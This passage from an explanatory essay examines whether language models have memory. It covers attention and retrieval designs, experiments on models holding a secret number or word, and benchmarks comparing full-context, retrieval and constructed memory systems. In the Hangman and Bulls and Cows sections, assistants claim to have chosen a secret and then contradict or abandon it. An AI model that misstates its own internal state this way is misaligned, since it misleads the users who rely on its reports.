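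Where the text is physically stored doesn't distinguish context from retrieval either. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) keeps the exact keys and values in the server's main memory and only a compact set of summaries on the graphics chip. At each step, the system uses the summaries to choose which keys and values to copy to the chip, up to 4,096 tokens for each key-value head and layer. A user would still say that her whole document was in the model's context.

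*MSA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to putting a document library inside attention. The model processes each document in advance and saves a compressed cache of it. For each question, the layers in the second half of the network score the documents and attend only to the highest-scoring ones. The design can handle 100 million tokens on two Nvidia A800 chips. As in RAG, the model processes the documents independently, and most of them have no effect on a given answer.

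### Selection by the model itself

These designs make the selection through calculations on vectors. Ho and colleagues instead have the model write down which parts of its context to use. They divide the text into numbered segments of about 2,000 tokens. The model can survey all the segments, name the ones to focus on, or work only from what it has written so far, and the software restricts attention accordingly. With no extra training, this reduced the number of tokens Gemma 4 31B attended to by 46%, while its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points. Naming a segment resembles querying a search tool, except that the segment is already in the cache.

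Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, go further and keep the full prompt out of the context window. The software stores the prompt as a variable in a Python session and gives the model only its length, a short excerpt from the beginning and instructions for reading the rest. The model then writes code to search the text, split it and pass pieces to further model calls. The model receives only a shortened version of what the code prints.

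If a user pasted in 20 years of medical records, for example, the model could write a program that finds every paragraph containing "allerg" and makes a separate model call to summarize each one. In one test, the prompts contained 1,000 documents and 6 to 11 million tokens, up to 40 times as much as GPT-5's window could hold. The extra model calls help when an answer depends on nearly every line, but the basic idea works without them, and *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) makes them optional.

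The researchers contrast their design with retrieval agents, which search a separate collection but load the user's prompt straight into the context window. In a recursive language model, the software treats the prompt like the collection, so the model reads a sentence the user has just pasted only if its code finds it, as it would with a sentence in a library of leaflets.

### Four ways to compare these systems

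These designs differ in what they store, what does the selecting, when it happens and how the selection was trained.

| System | What it stores | What selects | When | Training of the selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG of Lewis and colleagues | Text passages and one vector for each | Search program | Once per question | Query encoder trained with the generator; document encoder fixed |
| Preloaded cache of Chan and colleagues | Cache of the whole collection | A person or program, then ordinary attention | Before any question, then at every token | None for the choice of documents |
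| Searched cache of Wu and colleagues | Keys and values from earlier in the document | Nearest-neighbour search | At every token, in one layer | Queries trained with the model; stored pairs fixed |
| Indexer in *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Full cache and index keys | Indexer | At every token, in every layer | Trained alongside the model to imitate its attention |
| Document selection of Chen and colleagues | Compressed caches of documents | Scoring in the attention layers | When a question arrives | Trained with the model |
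| Declared attention of Ho and colleagues | Full cache | The model, in words | Whenever it changes focus | None |
| Recursive models of Zhang and colleagues | The prompt as text | The model, in code | Repeatedly during the task | Usually none; two small models trained for it |

No column separates the use of context from retrieval. The recursive models store the user's prompt as text, just as RAG stores its library. Timing doesn't separate them either, since *MemOnce* (2026) searches a bank of stored model states only once, and contrasts this with methods that repeat the selection in every layer or for every token.

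Training doesn't reliably separate retrieval from attention either. Chen and colleagues argue that RAG is limited because its search and its model don't learn together. That is true of systems that combine a ready-made search program with a ready-made model, but in the original RAG system, Lewis and colleagues trained the query encoder to make correct answers more likely. DeepSeek first trained its indexer to predict where full attention would concentrate, with the rest of the model frozen, and then trained both at once. Even then, the indexer learned only from how well it matched the main attention, while the rest of the model learned from predicting text. In that respect, the original RAG system connected its search more closely to its answers than DeepSeek's current attention mechanism does.

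The objection therefore undermines a sharp contrast between attention and database retrieval. If the context window counts as memory because attention looks things up by content, there is no good reason to exclude a database that does the same. But the objection doesn't show that a large window makes retrieval a form of memory. Attention is a search whether the window holds three tokens or a million, so if searching is enough for memory, a model with a tiny window has memory too.

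Zhoubian and colleagues count retrieval as memory only when the search happens inside the model. They regard sparse attention as a way of controlling access to existing memory. They exclude RAG because separate software runs the search, but include kNN-LM, which searches a store as part of predicting each word. On this definition, a collection of documents could become memory without any change to its contents if engineers moved the search into the network. The definition is reasonable for deciding what belongs in a survey of model designs, but less convincing as an account of remembering. If engineers loaded the library of drug leaflets into Chen and colleagues' system, the attention layers would do the searching, but the assistant would have acquired none of the leaflets from its conversations with the user.

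## Whether a model holds anything that is not written in its context

With or without retrieval, a language model works from text or from vectors computed from text. A person can also keep in mind something she has never said or written down. If a friend asks her to think of a number from 1 to 10, she can pick 4, say only that she is ready, and hold the number in working memory while she answers questions about it for the next five minutes.

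If a language model holds only what is written in its context, that context is more like a notepad than like working memory. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* that the usual tests don't distinguish the two. In the n-back task that Gong and colleagues gave ChatGPT, every letter stays in the prompt, where the model can look back at it, whereas a person has to remember letters that have disappeared. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a latent state, which is information that a model maintains across turns even though it isn't written in the context.

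### Ten questions about one number

The researchers told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without saying it. After a reply confirming that the assistant had thought of one, they asked whether it was a particular number. They asked about each number from 1 to 10 in a separate conversation and ran each conversation 200 times.

Someone who has chosen a number x and answers honestly says yes to the question about i only if x = i. So

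P(yes to 1) + … + P(yes to 10) = P(x = 1) + … + P(x = 10) = 1

The sum is 1 even if she favours some numbers. If she picks 7 in 60% of games and 3 in the rest, the two numbers contribute 0.6 and 0.4.

Eleven of the 17 models scored below 0.05, meaning they said no to nearly every number. Huang and colleagues suggest that these models were estimating whether a guess was likely to be right, and a guess among ten numbers is usually wrong. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 and favoured 7, saying yes to it 60.5% of the time. All these models are now old, as the newest came out in the first half of 2025.

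A score near 1 is weak evidence of a hidden number. A model that always picked 7 would score exactly 1, and a model that picked nothing and said yes at random to one question in ten would also score 1 on average. GPT-4o's score looks like a coincidence, because it was 2.18 for numbers from 1 to 3 and 0.08 for numbers from 1 to 20. A score near 0 is more informative, since a model that denies all ten numbers can't be honestly reporting one of them.

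### Contradictions and a number trick

In a second experiment, GPT-4o had to think of an object and compare it with others by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The researchers counted a contradiction when no object on their list of 60 fitted all its answers, for example after it said that its object was heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. GPT-4o lasted 74.55 questions on average and answered all 250 without a contradiction in 13.5% of games. The smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 41.43 questions and never reached 250.

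Huang and colleagues blame the lack of a latent state, but one of their own checks suggests that other problems mattered more. When they told GPT-4o at every step which object it had chosen, it still finished only 21% of games. When they also gave it the correct rankings of the objects, it finished 27.5%. It still contradicted itself in nearly three quarters of games with this information in its context, so it is evidently bad at making 250 comparisons in a row, whether or not it has a latent state.

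The third test used a magician's trick. The model was told to think of four numbers, repeat them to make eight, and then move, remove and set aside numbers. The steps guarantee that the last number left matches the one set aside. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o named matching numbers in 3 of 150 trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did so in all 150.

R1 could have succeeded without holding four numbers all along, because a reasoning model can invent them when the final question comes and work through every step then. A model could also pass by answering 7 both times, and about two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved a 7.

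### Why a silent choice leaves no trace

The text and the weights determine everything in the key-value cache, however much room it has. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) explains that chance enters the computation only when the software selects a token from the model's probabilities, and that token then becomes part of the text. So if two conversations contain exactly the same tokens, their caches can't hold different secret numbers, such as 4 in one and 9 in the other.

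Under this argument, a model can still hold a choice that the text determines. After the words "think of a number", its vectors might already encode 7, just as Llama's vectors for *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* encoded each passage's position in the book. In this sense, models do hold things that nobody has written down. But an ordinary model can't hold a choice that could have been different in an identical conversation.

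GPT-4o doesn't seem to have made even a fixed choice of this kind. The text before the question was the same in every trial, so if the model had already encoded a number there and reported it honestly, it would have said yes to that number every time and never to any other. Instead, it sometimes said yes to each of several numbers, including 6 in 20% of trials.

### Asking a model what it chose

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, tried to follow a model's secret choice throughout a game. They gave the model ten numbers, or ten named things, and told it to choose one secretly. A second model then tried to identify the choice with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy which item it had chosen, so the question could not affect the game.

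GPT-4o's selection changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with named things, and nearly every model changed its selection at least once in almost every game. Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. With reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its selection more often with numbers (54% of turns, up from 38%) but less often with named things. Luo and colleagues interpret the changes as drift in an internal belief.

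Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, offers the simpler explanation that the models had never made a selection, so they had none to drift from. The question about the secret adds new text, so the answer shows what the model favours after reading the question and doesn't necessarily show an earlier selection.

To test this, Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", so every run that reached this point contained the same text. When asked about their choice, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the instructions instead named option 8 as the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability, and the drift almost disappeared. When the software first sampled a choice and added it to the conversation history, later answers followed that choice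 in about 99% of cases.

These newer models could thus stay consistent with a secret once it was written in the text. Luo and colleagues tried to stop the drift by training Qwen2.5-14B to keep its probabilities close to those of its first report. This cut the changes from 37% of turns to 14%, but the answers still didn't fit one number, and another model, acting as judge, found a contradiction in every game.

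Evidence of an earlier commitment would have to come from inside the model. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) looks for such evidence in Qwen3-8B as it decides between walking and driving. It uses a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors, to examine Qwen3-8B's vectors at several points before the decision appears in the text. The paper calls its evidence preliminary, and it tests a decision that follows from a prompt, which is different from a freely chosen secret.

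### Hangman with a private note

In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and shows where each correctly guessed letter belongs. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model restricted to the visible conversation can't host the game properly.

Suppose the player has uncovered "_ a t" and guesses c. The host must say yes if the secret word is "cat" and no if it is "bat". The conversation so far is the same in both cases, so a model that has only the conversation says yes with the same probability in both. It therefore can't be certain to answer correctly in both cases.

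The proof needs a qualification similar to the one about always picking 7. A program that used the word "planet" in every game could work from the visible conversation alone, answer consistently and never reveal the word. The theorem therefore covers only secrets that can differ between games with the same visible conversation so far.

The researchers stopped each game after four turns and made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret word. In the others they asked whether the secret was a particular word, testing five candidates that fitted the conversation, including the one revealed. The model passed if it accepted the revealed word and rejected the other four. In a second task, designed to resemble training for medical students, the model played a patient with a hidden illness. The table gives the percentage of 50 games that two of the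 models passed with different kinds of memory.

| What the model could use | Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | Hangman, Qwen3 235B | Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 12 | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| Mem0, which retrieves stored facts | 6 | 8 | 50 | 18 |
| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 82 | 98 | 54 | 82 |
| Private note, updated when the model chose | 72 | 78 | 50 | 26 |
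| Private note, updated every turn by a fixed procedure | 98 | 100 | 96 | 56 |

Mem0 couldn't help much in Hangman because it extracts facts from a conversation, and the secret word was never in it. In one game, its store recorded that the player had six lives and wanted to guess the letter h, but did not contain a secret word. A private note had a line for the secret, which the software put back into the prompt on each turn. The notes typically used fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the accumulated reasoning.

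Having a place to keep the secret was not always enough for a model to pass. On the diagnosis task, the smaller Qwen3 32B passed only 18% of games when it had a note updated every turn. Baldelli and colleagues report that this model had a strong tendency to name the illness in the conversation.

They also tried Hangman in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in November 2025. All three played as if they had a word until they were pressed, and then said they had none. Gemini's summary of its hidden reasoning showed that it had chosen "galaxy" on the first turn, but when the player asked about the letter A, it reasoned from the word "jungle" and said no.

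### Bulls and Cows

A year later, Kocakir and Ugurdag tested ChatGPT's voice mode with Bulls and Cows. The host thinks of a number with five different digits and, after each guess, says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but misplaced. If the secret is 12345, the guess 12385 has four digits in the right place, and 45987 has two misplaced digits.

There are 27,216 possible numbers, so a computer can check after every answer which ones still fit. The researchers' program always guessed one of these at random. They played five games in Turkish on 26 November 2026. ChatGPT claimed to have chosen a number in every game, but each time its answers ruled out every possible number, on the fourth turn at the earliest and the seventh at the latest.

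In one game, 73685 was the only number consistent with ChatGPT's first six answers. When the program guessed it, ChatGPT said that two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT gave one that contradicted most of its own answers in four of the games, and said it had forgotten in the fifth.

The sample is small, but simulations suggest why hosts contradict themselves so quickly in such games. A host that ignores its earlier answers contradicts itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games. Even a host that takes them into account on 95% of turns does so in 12% of games, because later answers cannot undo a single inconsistent one.

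A better model might avoid contradictions without having a secret number. Before each reply, it could pick at random a number that fits its earlier replies and score the guess against that. Its games would look exactly like an honest host's, and in the simulations both lasted 5.92 guesses on average. Flawless play therefore doesn't show that a model has a latent state. Copying the conversation, as Baldelli and colleagues do, is a stronger test because such a host might reveal one number in one copy and accept a different number in the next.

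Kocakir and Ugurdag propose keeping the secret outside the model. A server draws the number at random, stores it where the model can't read it and scores the guesses. Before the first guess, the server also publishes a fingerprint of the number, computed so that nobody can recover the number from it or substitute a different one later. The assistant as a whole then has a secret and can prove it, although the model that talks to the player never has access to the number.

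### Whether hidden reasoning outlasts the turn

Many current models reason in text that the user doesn't see, and a model could write its number there. This works only if the software supplies that text again on the next turn, which until recently it often didn't. Anthropic's *Context windows*, an older help page, describes the context as a "working memory" but explains that the system removed reasoning from earlier turns.

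According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus models from 4.5 onward and Sonnet models from 4.6 onward now keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, as do Haiku 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models. Older models, including Sonnet 4.5, the version of Claude that played Hangman in 2025, keep it only until the current turn is complete. OpenAI gives developers encrypted reasoning that they can send back, and some of its models have a setting that brings reasoning from earlier turns into the next one.

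These rules are for developers who build on the models, and consumer apps may work differently. Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation of whether ChatGPT's voice mode keeps its reasoning. Even where the reasoning is kept, it contains the secret only if the model wrote it there, and Claude may skip reasoning when a request seems simple. Opus 5.5 also can't read reasoning that Fable 5.2 produced, so an application that switched from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 in the middle of a game would lose the secret.

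### Private text as working memory

Baldelli and colleagues call their note a "private working memory". Huang and colleagues regard such devices as a way around the problem and compare them to calculators, which make arithmetic trivial, though schools still test whether children can add.

A note is more like a slip of paper than a calculator, because it only stores what the model wrote, whereas a calculator does the arithmetic. In Hangman, the model still has to check each letter against the word. Someone who writes "planet" on a slip and hides it in her pocket can host the game well, but we wouldn't say she kept the word in her working memory.

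The slip is outside the woman, however, and whether hidden reasoning is outside depends again on whether the model or the whole assistant is doing the remembering. The model reads the word from its context like any other word. For the assistant, hidden reasoning works much like a thought the woman keeps to herself. The other player can't see it, it guides each answer, and the assistant can revise it during the game. People often keep a phone number in mind by silently repeating it, which also means putting it into words and taking it in again. It therefore seems fair to call hidden reasoning the assistant's working memory, provided that the software keeps it between turns.

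Anyone who insists that working memory must not rely on text can look to other designs, such as the recurrent networks that Huang and colleagues suggest testing. *Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) adds a state to a frozen language model, updates it after each observation and uses it to adjust the model's next prediction, so the earlier text need not be in the context. Such a state could carry a lot of unwritten information from turn to turn. But if the system computes the state only from what it has observed, two identical conversations still produce the same state, even when that state represents several possibilities with their probabilities. To think of a number as a person does, the system would also have to pick one of those possibilities at random and store the result.

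## Long contexts, retrieval and constructed memories tested on the same material

An assistant that can't keep a secret number in mind may still answer questions about the past well, because users mostly ask about things they once said, which are on record. Engineers can use this record in three ways. The full-context method puts the whole history into the prompt. Raw-history retrieval searches the unedited record and fetches a few passages. A constructed memory consists of summaries, extracted facts or linked notes that the system writes in advance and later searches instead of the record.

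Accuracy tests can show whether a model is able to use everything that fits in its context window. They can also show whether repeatedly writing and revising memories, as many agent builders recommend, gives better answers than simply searching the log.

### What the tests ask

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. In the standard version, LongMemEval-S, a history has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens. The user mentions the important facts only in passing, for example by asking for help with car insurance after buying a car. An answer can depend on up to six sessions, scattered among unrelated ones. One question asks how many days passed between the user's visits to two New York museums. Others test whether the system keeps track of facts that change, or whether it correctly responds that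 the user never mentioned something.

LoCoMo has nearly 2,000 questions about ten long conversations, each between two people. A made-up example would be asking when one of two friends started the pottery class she mentioned in the spring. The conversations average 16,000 tokens, so current models can easily read one in full.

BEAM has conversations of various lengths, and its BEAM-100K version has 20 conversations with 20 questions each. BEAM tests ten abilities, including summarizing, putting events in order and dealing with contradictions. For example, a user might say both that she is allergic to penicillin and that she has no allergies, and a contradiction question would then ask whether she has any allergies.

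Another language model usually grades the answers, and different studies use different graders. Scores from separate studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

### How well models use a full window

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that the models of the time used information at the beginning and end of a long prompt better than information in the middle. Wu and colleagues found a related weakness a year later. GPT-4o answered 87% of the LongMemEval questions correctly when its prompt contained only the relevant sessions, but 60.6% when it contained the whole history, which included those sessions.

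In *Facts as First-Class Objects* (March 2026), Zahn and Chana found no such effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They filled the prompt with invented facts about how strongly certain drugs bind to their targets, then asked for single values. Accuracy stayed at 99 to 100% as they increased the number of facts from 10 to 7,000. The 7,000 facts took up 97.5% of the model's 200,000-token window, and 8,000 did not fit. The model also made no mistakes on 1,000 facts that differed only in details such as the name of a mutation. The older GPT-4o got every question wrong at 3,000 facts, or about 81,000 tokens.

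Questions like these are about as easy as long-context questions get, because each one names a drug and a target, and only one sentence in the prompt gives the answer. Zahn and Chana point out that *Lost in the Middle* used narrative passages, which are harder to match to a question. They also tried 19 questions that required two facts, such as the binding value of whichever drug acts on two named proteins. With 500 facts in the prompt, or about 14,000 tokens, the model answered 6 correctly, so it had trouble combining facts even when most of its context window was empty.

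Their own design, Knowledge Objects, stores each fact in a database under its subject and relation. It got 15 of the 19 right, but the questions suited this design unusually well because they were all about named subjects and relations.

LongMemEval is closer to what an assistant has to do. The table shows how often various models answered correctly with the whole history in the prompt. The figures come from Wu and colleagues and from three 2026 papers: *Beyond the Context Window* by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* by Bao, Zhang and colleagues, and *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* by Zhou, Wang and colleagues.

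| Model | Correct on LongMemEval-S (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 30 billion weights | 22.2 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.4 | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | Wu and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48.2 | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | Wu and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.6 | Bao and colleagues |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.4 | Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit |

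Differences in grading are unlikely to explain a range of 60 points. Window size can't explain it either, since the two Llama models have the same window and the larger model did worse. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the table is a poor guide to the best accuracy now possible. It does show that a model can make little use of a history that fits easily in its window.

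### Six constructed memories and a plain search

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues made the most careful comparison of constructed memories with retrieval from the raw history. They gave six memory systems the same histories and used the same Qwen3 model to write the memories and answer the questions.

The systems store different things in memory. Mem0 and LightMem extract short facts, and A-Mem writes notes and links them. SimpleMem extracts facts with details such as dates, then has the model plan each search. HyperMem sorts facts into episodes and topics. MemoryBank summarizes each session and also keeps the original exchanges.

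For raw-history retrieval, the software used one of two encoders to compute a vector for each message, then fetched the ten messages closest to the question. The table gives accuracy in percent. The raw-history rows are for searches of all messages, which scored highest on each test.

| Method | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|
| Full context, up to 100,000 tokens | 22.2 | 24.4 |
| Raw history, older encoder (MiniLM) | 63.2 | 56.2 |
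| Raw history, newer encoder (Qwen3) | 78.0 | 56.0 |
| LightMem | 64.0 | 51.5 |
| HyperMem | 61.8 | 40.1 |
| Mem0 | 57.0 | 42.7 |
| MemoryBank | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| A-Mem | 47.4 | 33.5 |
| SimpleMem | 46.4 | 29.0 |

No constructed memory matched the best plain search on either test. The closest system was 2.3 points behind on BEAM (MemoryBank) and 14 points behind on LongMemEval (LightMem). The choice of encoder made a large difference on LongMemEval. With the older encoder, searching all messages did slightly worse than LightMem, but searching only the user's messages did slightly better, at 65.6%.

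LightMem uses the older encoder, so it might have improved with a better one too. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept each system's memories unchanged and combined eight search methods with eight limits on how much retrieved text the model received. They used the same instructions for answering throughout. Raw-history retrieval was still the strongest overall.

Plain search did better even on questions about facts that had changed, which constructed memories are supposed to be good at. On LongMemEval, the best plain search got 88.9% of these right and the best of the six memory systems got 79.2%. The constructed memories had their clearest advantage on questions that the history doesn't answer, where the right response is to say so. The best of them scored 76.7% on LongMemEval and 76.2% on BEAM, compared with 70.0% and 61.2% for plain search, though the LongMemEval difference is only two questions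 out of 30. Constructed memories may do better here because a short list of facts gives a model less material for a wrong answer.

A very small Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, also answered the LongMemEval questions better with a constructed memory, at every limit on the length of the retrieved text. The advantage shrank with larger models and higher limits.

Mem0 benefited from better-written memories. When GPT-4o mini wrote them, its score on BEAM rose from 42.7% to 54.2%, still slightly below plain search. Using GPT-4o mini changed most of the other systems' scores by only a few points.

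### Lost in writing or missed in the search

If an assistant recommends a dentist in Leeds to the user who moved to Bristol, the system may have failed to store the move or to retrieve it.

Zhou and colleagues separated these possibilities with an oracle test, which skips the search. BEAM's annotations identify the messages that support each answer. The researchers traced those messages to whatever each system had written from them and gave that material directly to the model. A low score suggests that the system lost information when it wrote its memories. A score well above the system's ordinary one means the information was stored but the search didn't find it.

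The model scored 77.7% when given the original messages, so it often failed even when it had the right evidence. It scored lower with memories from LightMem, SimpleMem, Mem0 and HyperMem, from 68.5% down to 55.0%. On questions about changed facts, it scored 32.5% with Mem0's memories and 72.5% with the original messages.

MemoryBank and A-Mem scored 79.5% and 78.8%, so they had preserved about as much useful information as the raw history. But their ordinary scores were 21 to 22 points lower even with the best search settings, and plain search of all messages had a similar gap. MemoryBank keeps the original exchanges, so its result partly reflects the use of raw text.

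The test is less exact for SimpleMem and HyperMem because their memories can be traced only to a block of 20 messages or a whole session. The model may therefore have received much irrelevant material along with the evidence, and this material may explain some of the two systems' deficit.

Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on MEME, a benchmark in which facts change and depend on one another. They searched each system's entire store using the right answers. Two systems that keep the original text came closest to the score for the original evidence, 57.5% compared with 61.6%. Since even these systems fell short, information missing from the store can't explain the whole gap.

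Summaries can lose information much faster. Zahn and Chana had Claude condense 2,000 of their drug facts to about a thirty-seventh of their original length, then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 8 correctly and said it didn't have the information for the other 12. When they shortened such lists by only half, Claude Opus could still answer 80% of the questions from its summary, but GPT-5.4 could answer none.

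The researchers also hid 20 unusual decisions, such as retrying a failed operation seven times instead of the usual three, in a long conversation about a software project. After one round of summarizing, 91% of the decisions remained, but only 46% were left after three rounds, and the model then followed the defaults without indicating that anything was missing. Patel had a similar complaint about Claude Code's summaries.

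### Why the studies disagree

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit seem to contradict Zhou and colleagues. In March 2026 they compared GPT-5-mini reading the full history with the same model reading 20 facts retrieved from Mem0. The model scored much higher with the full history on both LongMemEval (82.4% compared with 49.0%) and LoCoMo (92.9% compared with 57.7%).

The paper also reports results on PersonaMem v2, which tests whether answers fit a user's habits and preferences. GPT-5-mini scored 69.8% with the full history and 62.5% with Mem0, a gap that was smaller than on the other tests but still clear. The paper's summary describes the constructed memory as performing just as well on this test, but that is true only in comparison with a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 60.5% with the full history.

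The results disagree mainly because different models read the history. Zhou and colleagues kept only the most recent 100,000 tokens, but this removed about an eighth of a typical LongMemEval history, too little to explain a score of 22.2%. Their Qwen3 model evidently made poor use of long prompts. They conclude that selecting relevant text matters more than supplying a lot of it, which is true for that model. GPT-5-mini, given the whole history, scored higher than Qwen3 did with their best search method. But Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit didn't test retrieval from the raw history, so their study doesn't show that GPT-5-mini needed all of it.

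Bao and colleagues show that changing the model can reverse the ranking of plain search and full context on the same questions. With GPT-4o-mini, their plain search scored 39.3% on MEME and the full context 29.3%. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the search scored 43.2% and the full context 63.2%.

Much of that reversal comes from questions in which a change to one fact affects another. Suppose a user says she always works from the office nearest her home, and later mentions that she has moved to Bristol. A search for her office may find the rule or her old office in Leeds, but it may well miss the remark about moving, which doesn't mention an office. On such questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 48.2% of the time with the full history and 3.7% with the search. Given exactly the right evidence, it was right 82.3% of the time, so it could usually work out the consequences, but the search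 rarely supplied that evidence.

Retrieval scores also depend heavily on the quality of the search. Bao and colleagues list three results for retrieval on LoCoMo, all with GPT-4o-mini and short answers: 30.2% in one earlier paper, 61.0% in another, and 85.8% in their own version. The paper that reported 30.2% introduced Nemori, a constructed memory that scored 74.4%, about 44 points above that paper's version of retrieval but 11 points below Bao and colleagues' version.

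Their version, RAW-RAG, cuts the history into overlapping pieces of 256 tokens and finds the 128 closest to the question. A second model then compares each piece directly with the question and picks the best 15. On MemoryAgentBench, another of their tests, leaving out this second step lowered the score by 3.9 points. Passing on 120 pieces instead of 15 lowered it by 14.6 points, so the answering model did worse with more text even though it still had the best pieces.

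RAW-RAG came first among the memory systems in six of seven comparisons, but some of its leads are tiny. On LongMemEval, it scored 87.53% and a constructed memory called Memora scored 87.40%, a gap of less than one question on a 500-question test. Bao and colleagues also took many of the competitors' scores from earlier papers instead of running the systems themselves.

On a version of PersonaMem v2, two constructed memories, EverMemOS (53.3%) and MemOS (50.7%), scored higher than RAW-RAG (49.6%). Both keep a profile of the user, which may help because a preference often has to be inferred from many small remarks.

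The evidence on revision is less favourable to constructed memories. Bao and colleagues examined 33,902 decisions that Mem0 made while reading LoCoMo and found that only 1.9% of them changed or deleted a stored fact. When they switched off changes and deletions, accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%.

Mem0 is designed to revise its memories, but it missed a change in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's LongMemEval tests. A user went to yoga twice a week at first and later three times, and Mem0 retrieved the old figure and answered incorrectly. This counts against the way Mem0 revises, but it doesn't show that revising is useless, since a better system would have caught the change.

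### The cost of rereading and the cost of writing

Constructed memories could still be worth having if they saved enough money. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculated the cost of asking GPT-5-mini n questions about a history of 101,600 tokens. In US cents, the costs are approximately

full context: 2.65 + 0.36(n − 1)

constructed memory: 4.37 + 0.13n

Reading the history for the first time costs 2.65 cents. Later questions cost less because the provider reuses the key-value cache and charges a tenth of the usual price for the repeated text. Writing the memory costs 4.37 cents, after which each question costs 0.13 cents. For one question, the full context is cheaper, at 2.65 cents compared with 4.50. By the tenth question, the constructed memory is slightly cheaper, at 5.7 cents compared with 5.9. After 20 questions, the constructed memory has cost 7.0 cents and the full context 9.5.

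The break-even point depends heavily on how far apart the questions are. Providers keep a cache only for a limited time, so a user who asks one question a week would pay the full 2.65 cents each time. The constructed memory would then be cheaper from the second question on.

Retrieval from the raw history avoids most of the cost of writing a memory. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the best plain search on LongMemEval used about 1,800 tokens per question, including the answer, while Mem0 supplied GPT-5-mini with about 1,050 tokens of retrieved facts. At GPT-5-mini's price of 25 cents per million input tokens, Mem0 saves about 0.02 cents per question. Computing vectors for the whole history would add roughly 0.2 cents to the cost of plain search. The constructed memory would therefore need more than 200 questions to recover the cost of writing it, and Zhou and colleagues' results indicate that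 its answers would probably be worse.

Writing memories also takes time. On one H100 chip, LightMem took 6.2 minutes to process a LongMemEval history, and A-Mem took more than three and a half hours. Answering a question took 1.1 seconds with plain search and 8.7 seconds with the full context.

These calculations assume that the history is finished before the questions begin. In a continuing conversation, the system has to keep writing. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Total Recall at What Cost?*, a study from August, measured the cost of conversations of up to 400 turns. With 200 tokens per turn, sending the whole transcript again at every turn means that the model has to take in a total of

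200 × (1 + 2 + … + 400) ≈ 16 million tokens

although the final transcript is only 80,000 tokens long. The total grows with the square of the number of turns, so a constructed memory has a good chance of becoming cheaper at some point.

The turn at which a memory system became cheaper than the transcript varied widely. With gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, Mastra Observational Memory was cheaper from the start, Mem0 from turn 82 and Hindsight from turn 356. With messages of 50 tokens, Hindsight never became cheaper within 400 turns. Accuracy on 665 LoCoMo questions ranged from 21 to 54%, depending on the system and the model, and no system was best on both cost and accuracy.

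### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests ask directly about something the user said, but an assistant often has to notice that an old remark matters when nobody asks about it. For example, a user who has mentioned her penicillin allergy before might not repeat it when she asks which antibiotics dentists prescribe. A system that could correctly answer "Am I allergic to penicillin?" might still fail to warn her. LongMemEval has only 30 questions about using a preference to give better advice. None of the tests of past conversations measures whether an assistant gets better at a job over months of doing it.

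They also mostly assume a single user. For *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) created workplace conversations with many participants, where the right answer can depend on who is asking. One colleague may use "token" for a piece of text and another for a login credential. The best memory system averaged 46.0%, and ordinary keyword search averaged 43.2%. The researchers had kept only questions that a retrieval-based system failed to answer, which should have put keyword search at a disadvantage.

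Better tests could fill these gaps, but scores can't settle which of these systems should be called memory. GPT-5-mini did better with the full history than with Mem0's facts, and people who regard the context window as memory can say that it remembered more. Those who think a memory must be written from experience can describe the same result as rereading a transcript.
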